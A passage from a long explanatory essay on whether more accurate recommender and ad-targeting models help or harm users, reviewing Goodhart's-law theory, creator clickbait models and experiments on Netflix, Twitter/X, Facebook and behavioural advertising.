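Predicting engagement more accurately helps users if engagement is positively related to value and harms them if the relation is negative. When pull is unrelated to value, the better model makes the user better off, but the shortfall compared with an app that predicts value itself grows from 0.69 to 0.97. A company's claim that its new model helped users and a critic's claim that they are missing out on more than before can therefore both be true. When the correlation between pull and value is −0.6, a video picked at random would be better for the user than the app's choice, and the better model makes the user worse off. The break-even point is a correlation of −0.5, so a small difference in the kind of videos on offer can decide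 whether accuracy helps. A single launch of a larger model raises accuracy by far less than in this example.

### Which part of engagement the model learns

A real model may learn more about value than about pull, or the reverse. Suppose value and pull are unrelated, and a model starts at r = 0.5, predicting both equally well, then improves to r = 0.6.

| What the model learns more about | Value of the video shown |
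|---|---|
| Nothing (r = 0.5) | 0.56 |
| Both equally | 0.67 |
| Only pull | 0.47 |
| Only value | 1.50 |

The three improvements reduce prediction error equally, but one harms the user, even though pull is unrelated to value. The model could be learning that the man who bought running shoes has a bad knee, or that he has less self-control after midnight.

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform whose extra knowledge is only about what attracts the user. The platform sells good and bad products to a user who learns about their quality by buying them. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. Shoes whose foam feels superb but collapses after some months would be an example. The platform knows no more than the user until it gains AI, which lets it tell from the behaviour of similar customers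 which products start out glossy. The user does not realise it can do so.

The platform can use this knowledge to help or harm the user. Suppose half of all products are good, and 60% of the bad ones but none of the good ones are glossy. The platform can steer the user towards a product that isn't glossy, which has a 71% chance of being good (50 / (50 + 20)), or sell him a glossy one, which is certain to be bad. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, selling glossy products is unprofitable, and both the user and the platform do better with AI than without it. If it lasts long enough, the platform's profits rise and the user is worse off. A larger catalogue then harms the user further, because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from.

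The harm depends on users not knowing what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any unexpected offer as a warning, and the platform could not exploit its knowledge. Under this model, products whose faults appear late are therefore likely to be more dangerous than those that buyers can judge within a week.

### Heavy tails and repeated use

Under a normal distribution extreme values are very rare, so hardly any video has a pull large enough to outweigh everything else. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine what happens when extreme values are more common. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their measure is the true goal plus an error, as in e = u + t. With normal errors, picking items with higher and higher scores keeps improving the goal. But if the goal has an upper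 limit and the errors follow a power law, so that huge errors are uncommon but not negligible, the goal improves at first and later falls back towards its value for an item picked at random. When no video is worth more than 1 to anybody, one with a pull of 50 ranks above even the most useful video with a small pull, so the top of the list fills up with the largest errors.

They estimate that with such errors, picking the top 1% is safe only if the goal and the measure have a correlation of about 0.99995. In the example above, u and e have a correlation of 0.45. Real feeds may have this problem. According to the essay *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), the content with the highest predicted engagement is very often clickbait, spam, scams or misinformation, which is why platforms add other signals to their rankings. But heavy tails can also help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if value has the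 heavier tail, the highest scores are an excellent guide to it. This could happen when a few songs or films matter enormously to the people who love them.

These results assume that errors are independent of value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on training language models, gives an example in which normally distributed errors affect only middling items. The system ends up with middling items however hard it searches for high scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes another kind of dependence, under which a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. So a company would need to know how large pull can get and how it varies with value.

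The example also covers only one viewing, and people's wishes can change with what they watch. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose wishes drift towards whatever the algorithm has shown him. They compared 100,000 versions of the algorithm, using a test that underestimated the drift. The test gave the user's own taste as much weight as 50 past items, when the true figure was 5. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true scores, but the version with the highest test score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that the version a company launches because it scored highest can be a bad choice even when the test is right about most versions.

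### When creators respond

The 100 videos in the example already existed, but creators make new ones to suit the ranking. In the model of Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, each creator decides how much quality and how much trickery, such as clickbait, to put into one item. Both raise engagement, but tricks are cheaper. The platform recommends whichever item would get the most engagement, ignoring any that the user would find worse than leaving. Creators earn money only if the platform recommends their item. In one version,

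value to the user = quality − tricks / tolerance + baseline

engagement = quality + tricks

Suppose tolerance and baseline are both 1, and tricks take no effort. A creator who makes an item of quality 0.5 can add 1.5 units of tricks before the user leaves. Engagement is then 2 and the value to the user is zero. A creator of equal quality who used fewer tricks would rank lower. If the platform picked items at random instead, neither quality nor tricks would improve a creator's chances, so creators would make no effort and each item would be worth 1, the baseline. In this example, engagement ranking produces higher-quality items than random selection but leaves the user worse off.

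Immorlica and colleagues prove that this happens whenever all users are alike and the baseline is above zero. Their platform predicts engagement perfectly, and random recommendation corresponds to r = 0 in the earlier example, so in this case perfect prediction is worse for users than no prediction. The result requires effortless content to have some value to users, which is plausible for a friend's holiday photos but much less so for documentaries. If the baseline is zero or below, users get nothing under either system.

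When users differ in tolerance, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random recommendation. Creators add tricks until one type of user is indifferent between watching and leaving, so users gain only from items made for less tolerant users. Immorlica and colleagues constructed cases with two types of user. In some, the types were similar enough for the more tolerant users to benefit from creators' efforts to please the others, and engagement ranking did better. In others, the types were further apart, and random recommendation did better.

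When users are identical, making tricks harder lowers the average quality of what people watch, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas. They also show that when users differ widely, ranking by quality can bring a platform more engagement than ranking by engagement, though quality is hard to observe.

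The model predicts that tricks and quality increase together, since a creator who uses more tricks needs more quality to keep the user. Immorlica and colleagues tested this with a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured tricks by angry tone and quality by number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a poor measure of quality here, because anger may attract them.

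### What a click leaves out

A click records that a user chose something, but not how much it was worth to them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows how much value a platform can lose for this reason alone, even if users choose wisely and creators use no tricks. In its model, the platform recommends two items on each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to every user, on average. Niche items are worth zero on average across users, because they are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everybody else. If 1 user in 100 is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to that fan.

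By the formulas of Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, a user offered two popular items picks one on 84% of visits. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, a user who isn't a fan of niche items picks one on 76% of visits. When fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement therefore never shows niche items and never finds out who the fans are. Under their alternative policy, the platform shows one item of each type for as long as the user's choices suggest that he may be a fan, which for most users is a single visit.

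The cost of this policy depends on how much the platform cares about later visits.

| Weight of each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform can thus keep nearly all of its engagement and, in this model, nearly all of the value it could offer users. But the gain is an average, and almost all of it goes to the fans. Its size also depends on the assumption that the value of niche items averages zero across users, which means that the fewer fans there are, the more each one likes these items. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where the platform did not know the values in advance, as long as few users liked niche items. They leave out boredom and changing tastes.

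In this model, better prediction would help users even if engagement remained the target. A larger recommender model that recognised fans from the behaviour of similar people would show them niche items, because fans pick one on almost every visit. If 1 user in 100 were a fan, engagement would rise by only 0.2%, but the average value to users would rise by more than half. In the two-selves model, by contrast, engagement could rise a lot while users became worse off.

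### The case for larger models

Netflix has tested whether better recommendations help people find more of what they like. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report an experiment on 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Netflix kept a random group on the old recommender and gave everyone else each improvement as it was launched. People with the improved recommender watched for 0.37% more hours, gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings and completed 1.3% more titles. A title counted as completed if someone watched it for a set time, such as 30 minutes, on the first day, or to the end if it was shorter.

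The improved recommender showed fewer of the most popular 5% of titles and more from the middle of the range. Better prediction therefore reduced the bias towards popular items that Besbes and colleagues describe. The least popular half of titles hardly appeared more often, probably because Netflix has too little data on who likes them.

The average title was no better a match than before. The share of plays that lasted 30 minutes and the share that earned a thumbs-up both fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people were watching extra titles they would otherwise have skipped, which were not as good as their first choices. So subscribers found more titles they liked, but also watched some extra ones they didn't like. The researchers all worked for Netflix. Some of the improvements changed how much weight the system gave to different user actions, so better prediction was not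 the only cause. Netflix also relies heavily on subscriptions and trains its system on signals meant to predict whether people will stay, whereas an ad-funded feed gains more directly from each extra hour people spend on it.

Larger models can also spare people irrelevant material, such as ads for fishing rods shown to somebody who never fishes. In the worked example with unrelated pull, raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the share of shown videos that are worse than ordinary from about 28% to 21%.

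Models can also learn to predict satisfaction, if the company measures it. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey asking people how well the video they just watched matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. Meta then trained a small additional model on the survey answers, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, and the figure rose to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

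Because the small model builds on the main one's predictions, a better main model could help it learn more from the same few survey answers. This is a good argument for larger models, although the figures are Meta's own. The survey question is also narrow, since a user watching in bed at one in the morning could honestly answer that a video matched his interests and still wish he had gone to sleep.

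### How to tell which case holds

A company could test whether better prediction helps or harms users by changing only the size of the model. It would train a small and a large model on the same target. Whenever they chose different videos, which are the only occasions when the change affects users, it would show one of the two choices at random and ask the user the next day whether they were glad to have watched it. If about 60% say yes, detecting a difference of one percentage point would require roughly 38,000 answers for each model (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). Meta collects thousands of survey answers a day, so collecting enough would take weeks.

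The company would also need to show some videos regardless of their predicted engagement, because its log contains only what earlier models selected. It could then check whether users' satisfaction with those videos rises with predicted engagement, and whether it drops among the videos with the highest predictions, as it would if a few were extremely hard to resist.

Purchases require different data, such as returns, complaints months later, and the price of the same product elsewhere. Uğurel and Yabe define regret as what the user lost by following a recommendation, and measuring that requires information about the options the user did not take as well as the choices made. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), another study of Netflix, estimates how much engagement the recommender produces but makes no precise claims about consumer welfare, because different explanations for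 the same choices imply different effects on welfare.

Creators respond to the ranking that most of their audience sees, so an experiment on a small share of users would miss their response. To measure it, the company would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language and wait for creators to adapt. Users' habits also take time to change, as they did at Pandora, so a 60-day test like Netflix's could miss much of the effect.

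## 2020 to 2026: experiments on feeds and the people who use them

Paying people to leave Facebook tests whether they are better off without it. Replacing their ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, tests the effect of the ranking. Only replacing a smaller model with a larger one tests the effect of size. The results can differ, since a user could be better off with Facebook than without it, worse off with the ranked feed than with a chronological one, and unaffected when Meta installs a larger model.

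### What Twitter's ranking picked

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users who installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension copied the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for each user, and covered the screen while it worked so that the user could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked how each tweet made the user feel and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

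Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed. The difference between the feeds therefore shows what the ranking adds beyond the user's choice of accounts.

| Measure | Ranked feed minus chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
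| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than 68% of the chronological ones. A difference of 0.06 is barely noticeable.

Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. People said they wanted its posts only slightly more than those in an unranked feed, and they wanted its political posts less. Milli and colleagues had expected readers of the ranked feed to feel happier and less angry, because companies keep the rankings that bring people back. Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, which were all the emotions in the survey.

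Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side. A Democrat, for example, would no longer see Republicans insulting Democrats but would still see Democrats insulting Republicans. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

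Changing how ties were broken reduced the problem. People could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied, and the first version ordered tied tweets at random. When the researchers instead ranked hostile tweets below the others they tied with, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more of their own side. However, nobody used either feed, and there were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

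Asking people about single tweets could miss what they care about more broadly. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured how much importance 715 American users of X gave to 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model labelled the values expressed by posts in their feeds. The researchers compared the order of these values using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30. The correlation between their own values and those that the ranking promoted from among these posts was −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

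Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to content that did not. The researchers estimate that Twitter's 2023 code gave a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. That is half the ratio implied by the weights Jeff Allen reported, but it would still let the provocative opinion in the earlier example outscore the holiday photo by about three to one. The explanation is plausible but untested. The study was observational, and its data on participants' own behaviour came from 961 actions by 149 of them.

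### Switching the ranking off, and on

Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, with Meta's cooperation. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), covers about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. Their political attitudes and feelings about the two parties did not detectably change. In other experiments in the same project, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

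These results are evidence against the claim that the ranking was making people hate each other in 2020. But the drop in time spent on the platform does not show whether users were glad of the ranking.

The participants had also used ranked feeds for years before the experiment, and switching off the ranking may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching the ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and some of these people were assigned to the ranked one.

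| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and only +0.14 and +0.12 are statistically distinguishable from zero. For example, 25.2% of people who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

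The ranked feed showed somewhat more conservative posts and reduced news organisations' share of posts by 58%. People who switched to it began following conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw those accounts' posts. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect. It may also be that people who had chosen a chronological feed were different to begin with. There were only about 1,200 of them, and they were older and more educated than the rest.

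A change in someone's view of the war in Ukraine is not a gain or loss to them under any of the four meanings of interest. It matters to other people, and to them if they would object to how it came about. The life satisfaction results are more direct evidence about welfare. Going by the published estimate and its significance level, the effect of switching the ranking on could be anything from a tiny improvement to a loss of about 0.10 standard deviations. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss of well-being over seven weeks, but not a modest one.

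All three studies of Twitter and X collected their data before January 2026, when X published the code of its Grok-based ranking model. The biases they found could be larger or smaller under the new model.

### Feeds that researchers ranked themselves

A chronological feed is a crude alternative because it gives up the benefits of ranking along with the faults. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings used by Facebook, X and Reddit with five new ones. A browser extension rearranged the posts, or replaced some of them, before users saw them. The study followed 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election.

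Two of the rankings promoted posts that a classifier rated as curious, compassionate or well reasoned, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth showed posts in which politicians or groups took positions unusual for their side, and a fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

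Taken together, the new rankings reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction is equivalent to about two and a half years of growth. A similar experiment on X had found a slightly larger effect of 2.1 points after ten days. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the X experiment altered the feeds of 1,256 users.

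Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but on X it rose by 19. Outsiders with a browser extension could not have increased time on X if it had already been showing people whatever kept them there longest. An engagement ranking can evidently fall short of its target, so a change that helps users need not reduce the time they spend on the platform.

But Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking that added news reduced hostility between the parties the most, but it also worsened people's experience the most. Only the ranking that both promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility without significantly worsening people's experience. The study measured only desktop use, while most people use social media on their phones. It also could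 not show how people who write posts would respond if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone.

Northwestern University (2026) reports a more favourable result for users from a two-month experiment. Researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that ranked toxic posts and people who post constantly lower. The third feed showed people less toxic material, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

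In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic content worsened users' mental health. For six weeks, their extension hid any post or comment on Facebook, X or Reddit that a classifier predicted more than a third of readers would call toxic. The 664 participants answered standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression before and after. Symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations among those with the filter, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts from some of the comparison group had no effect on mental health, so seeing fewer posts does not explain the result.

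Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Much of what the filter removed came from people the users knew or agreed with, so removing an uncle's rant about the council, for example, would also keep a user from learning that he was angry about it. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics.

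The result comes from a small sample, and Stray and colleagues used the same technical system but saw no change in well-being when they moved or replaced posts. Still, the result complicates the case against optimising for engagement. Toxic posts increase engagement, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). If both findings hold, hiding such posts reduces engagement and makes users feel worse. In this case, engagement would be a better guide to users' mental health than their stated dislike of hostile tweets.

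### Paying people to leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues. Before the 2018 midterm elections, they asked about 2,700 American Facebook users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then offered 102 dollars to a random group of those who had asked for less than that. People had a reason to answer honestly, because someone who would have accepted 80 dollars but asked for 150 lost the chance to be paid.

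Subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations among those who left Facebook, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. They also knew less about the news and were less polarised. The typical participant had asked for about 100 dollars to give up Facebook, even though people were slightly happier without it. People may have overestimated how much they would miss it, and after four weeks away they asked for somewhat less to stay off it. But a measure of happiness leaves out some of what Facebook offers, such as news of a cousin's wedding, which a person can reasonably want even if it doesn't make them happier.

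A later experiment by Allcott and colleagues, before the 2020 election, found a gain of about 0.06. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) looked at Facebook's arrival. The site opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students who already had access with students who did not yet. As Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report these results, they can be set beside the experiments on ranking:

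| Change | Effect on well-being or mental health |
|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | 0.09 better |
| Leaving Facebook before the 2020 election | 0.06 better |
| Facebook's arrival at colleges, 2004–2006 | 0.085 worse |
| Ranked feed on X instead of a chronological one | 0.03 worse (not significant) |
| Chronological feed on X instead of a ranked one | 0.01 worse (not significant) |
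| Hiding toxic posts | 0.15 worse |

The studies used different questionnaires, so small differences between rows mean little. The row on colleges shows why the comparisons need to stay separate. Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so a feed-ranking algorithm cannot have caused the harm to those students. Braghieri and colleagues suspect that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. People could do this on any version of the site, and a better or worse ranking model might change it only slightly.

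### Staying because the others stay

In the 2018 experiment, only the participants left Facebook, while their friends stayed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how much this matters. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the students would need to be paid, or would pay, if the other students at their university left too. The researchers told the students that their answers could take effect, to give them a reason to answer seriously.

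Students wanted an average of 59 dollars to leave TikTok and 47 dollars to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. They would have paid 28 dollars for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and 10 dollars for everyone to leave Instagram. Many students therefore use an app they would prefer nobody used, because leaving alone means missing jokes, party invitations and the conversations about them.

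This weakens the defence of revealed preference, which treats every visit to TikTok as a decision in its favour. Each visit shows that the user prefers the app to being left out, but the app is part of the reason that people who stay away are left out. The estimates come from students, who probably face stronger social pressure than adults with jobs and children. They also depend on students correctly imagining a campus without TikTok, which none of them had experienced recently. The pressure to stay would exist however the feed was ranked, as long as their peers used the app.

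### Limits people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure people's failure to stop using apps when they mean to, which is a different problem from not wanting to be left out. They used an app that recorded the phone use of about 2,000 Americans. One random group could set its own daily time limits for apps such as Facebook and Instagram, with no payment for doing so. People who always stop when they mean to would have no use for a limit, but this group used the apps about 16% less over the next twelve weeks.

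The economists paid another group for about three weeks to use the apps less. This group still used them less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. The economists then built a model of a person with habits and imperfect self-control, and fitted it to the behaviour of the two groups. When they removed the self-control problem from the model, predicted social media use fell by 31%. By this estimate, a person who spends 145 minutes a day on these apps would spend 100 if they could stick to their intentions.

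The two-selves model can illustrate what that means for welfare. If a user wants ten videos and watches 14.5, then p/(1 − p) is 4.5 and the moreishness p is about 0.82. Using the earlier values, he gains 3 from each of the ten videos he wants and loses 1 for the time each of the 14.5 takes. The session is therefore worth 15.5 to him, compared with 20 if he had stopped at ten. This is only an illustration, because the 31% also includes sessions he never meant to start, but it shows that an app can be worth having even when unwanted use is common.

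The estimate depends on the economists' model, which treats what people plan in advance as what they really want. It also covers the apps as a whole, including their rankings, notifications and endless scrolling. To learn how much of the 31% comes from ranking, the researchers would have had to offer the same limits to people with ranked feeds and people with unranked ones.

### Personalised shelves

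The best experimental evidence for personalisation is the field experiment mentioned earlier, which Robert Donnelly, Ayush Kanodia and Ilya Morozov describe in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2024). At a large online retailer, customers who saw personalised rankings looked at more products and bought more than customers who saw a list of bestsellers.

More purchases could mean better matches or more pressure to buy, so the researchers estimated consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price and the effort of searching. If a lamp is worth 80 dollars to a woman, costs 60, and takes her 5 dollars' worth of time to find, her surplus is 15 dollars. The researchers couldn't directly observe what a purchase was worth to a buyer, so they inferred it from behaviour. For example, someone who scrolls past cheap lamps and pays more for a brass one must value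 brass. Uğurel and Yabe report that the gains to customers were substantial but uneven, even though the retailer's ranking gave some weight to its own profit.

This result is more likely in a shop than on a feed because the buyer pays an amount she would notice, usually arrives with something in mind, and stops buying from the retailer if the lamps disappoint. But the surplus measures only what customers chose. The researchers took each purchase as proof that the buyer valued the item, so a lamp she later regretted buying would still count as a gain. The experiment shows that, by the standard of revealed preference, personalisation can help buyers even when the seller is partly serving itself. A survey of the same customers a month later could have tested this by a stricter standard.

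### Larger models against smaller ones

None of these experiments changed only the size of a model. Of the company tests described earlier, Kuaishou's compared model sizes but reported revenue, while ByteDance's and Netflix's changed more than the size.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied an experiment in which a short-video platform promoted, between one and five in the morning, clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users who got the campaign. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to the platform learning more about users' tastes. In their account, it had previously shown some users too few celebrity videos, and those users' response to the clips corrected the error. Usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

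A larger model could make the same correction without any campaign. Whether these people were better off depends on the standard used, because the videos suited them better but they were also awake at three in the morning. The experiment measured usage, so its results do not distinguish between videos that suit people and videos that keep them from sleeping.

The experiments on ranking might give an estimate of the effect of model size, but only if the effect of prediction grows in proportion to accuracy, as in the example with a hundred videos. A chronological feed makes no predictions about the user, so the gap between it and a ranked feed is the effect of all the prediction a platform does. On Twitter, the ranked feed scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed on whether people wanted the tweets, but 0.18 lower for political tweets. If the effect is proportional,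 a model that was 2% more accurate would widen these gaps by 0.0012 and 0.0036 standard deviations.

That proportion is a guess, because a larger model may learn different things about people than a smaller one does. The ranked feed also drew on tweets from accounts the user did not follow, so the feeds differed in more than prediction. Detecting a difference as small as the calculated 0.0012 standard deviations would take about 11 million survey answers for each model, at the significance level and power assumed earlier. The test proposed earlier, which covers only items on which the two models disagree, would need far fewer answers, but only the platform could run it.

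## 2019 to 2026: experiments on ads and what people buy

A conversion records that someone saw an ad and then bought the product. It doesn't show whether they would have bought it anyway, what other shops charged, how good the product was or whether the buyer regretted it. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by hiding ads from some people and by comparing advertised products with what a search would have found.

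### Purchases that would have happened anyway

Suppose a shoe shop can show its ad to either a man who already has the shoes in his online basket or a woman who has never heard of the brand.

| Person | Chance of buying without the ad | Chance with the ad | Effect of the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with the shoes in his basket | 20% | 21% | +1 point |
| Woman new to the brand | 0.5% | 2.5% | +2 points |

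A model trained to predict conversions picks the man, because 21% is more than 2.5%. The shop would gain twice as much by showing the ad to the woman. The last column is the ad's incremental effect, which nobody can observe for a single person, because each person either sees the ad or doesn't. The shop can estimate it for a group by withholding the ad from some people at random. If 30 in 1,000 people buy after seeing the ad and 27 in 1,000 buy without it, the ad caused 3 sales per 1,000 people, although the shop's report may show 30 conversions.

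More accurate prediction can make the problem worse. A larger model that learns to recognise full baskets will make smaller errors and show the ad to more people like the man. If the platform tests this model by counting purchases that follow an ad, conversions will rise even if the shop's total sales barely change. To see whether total sales rose, the platform would have to count every purchase in both test groups, including those people made without first seeing an ad. The conversion gains that Meta reports for its larger models could include some sales that would have happened anyway.

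An advertiser can therefore pay more for ads than they bring in. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) reviews the economics of behavioural advertising, which selects ads using records of what a person has done online. It cites a randomised field experiment by Thomas Frick, Rodrigo Belo and Rahul Telang, in which the ad platform contributed 4.35% of the profit from the ads but charged the merchant about 8.12% of it.

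The incremental effect matters to the buyer too. If the man would have bought the shoes anyway, the ad can only have saved him time or found him a better offer. If the woman bought only because of the ad, the whole purchase is the ad's effect on her, and the sale alone doesn't show whether it left her better or worse off.

### What a search would have found

*Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) compared the products in people's ads with alternatives they could have bought. In the first of two studies, 487 Americans who mainly used Google's Chrome browser visited news, entertainment and other websites on their own computers. On each of three sites, they copied the link behind the first ad they saw for a physical product, which produced 1,169 usable products. For each one, research assistants searched Google for a rival product, and the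 researchers picked a random product from an ad shown to another participant.

Participants rated up to nine products in random order on seven-point scales, in most cases at least a week later. They saw each product's picture, description, brand and price, and learned who the seller was only after giving most of their ratings.

Participants found the products in their own ads more relevant than those in other people's ads, but still not very relevant. The rival products from the search scored about as well as those in participants' own ads. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues infer that knowing what kind of product someone might want was enough to produce the whole gain in relevance. Average interest in buying was below the midpoint of the scale for all three groups of products.

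In 2023, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues added a second study, with about 490 people, which replicated the first. (Their counts for both studies vary by two or three people between versions of the work.) This time they took into account whether participants had already searched for the advertised product, and they reported in 2024 that doing so eliminated the ads' advantage in relevance over random products. The ads had mainly reminded people of things they had already looked for, which can be useful but doesn't save them the search.

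The sellers in the ads were smaller than those in the search results, and their websites typically had about a seventh as many monthly visits. Twenty websites accounted for half of the search results but only 35% of the ads, so ads gave lesser-known shops a better chance of being seen. But more of the advertised sellers had an F, the lowest grade, from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that rates businesses. The advertised sellers also averaged 3.41 stars out of five on a customer review site, compared with 3.53 for the sellers in the search results.

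The rival products were on average 10% cheaper than the advertised ones, but they were different products, and participants expected the advertised ones to be of higher quality. A fairer comparison uses the 609 advertised products in the first study that other shops also sold. For these, the advertised price was about 8% below the average of the other prices on the first page of search results, but about 8% above the lowest.

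For example, if the ad offers running shoes for 90 dollars, the other shops charge about 97.50 on average and the cheapest about 83.50. A buyer who clicks on the ad pays less on average than one who picks a shop from the first page at random, but about 6.50 more than one who checks every shop on that page, typically about five. A buyer in a hurry could therefore reasonably take the ad's offer. The researchers' summary, that ads are associated with higher prices for identical products, holds in the first study only when the ad is compared with the cheapest shop.

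To combine price with the other measures, the researchers estimated consumer surplus. They treated an answer above the midpoint on interest in buying as a decision to buy. From these decisions they estimated a score V for each product, based on its price and on how good, relevant and familiar it seemed. The expected surplus, apart from a constant that cancels out in comparisons, is

surplus = ln(e^V + 1) / α

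where α is the value of an extra dollar to the buyer, in the same units as V. If α is 0.05, a product with a V of −2 has an expected surplus of 2.54 dollars, and one with a V of −1.5 has 4.03. Both are positive although he would probably buy neither, because the option to buy has some value and he can always decline. By this measure, the random products were worth least to participants. After the researchers accounted for the quality of sellers, the products from the search were worth slightly more than those in the ads.

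These studies rely on what people said they might buy, so they can't measure disappointment with a product after it arrives. They covered display ads on desktop computers, and the results may not apply to Facebook and Instagram. Those platforms have more data about their users than most websites do, and their ads could be better or worse for buyers.

### Nine years without ads

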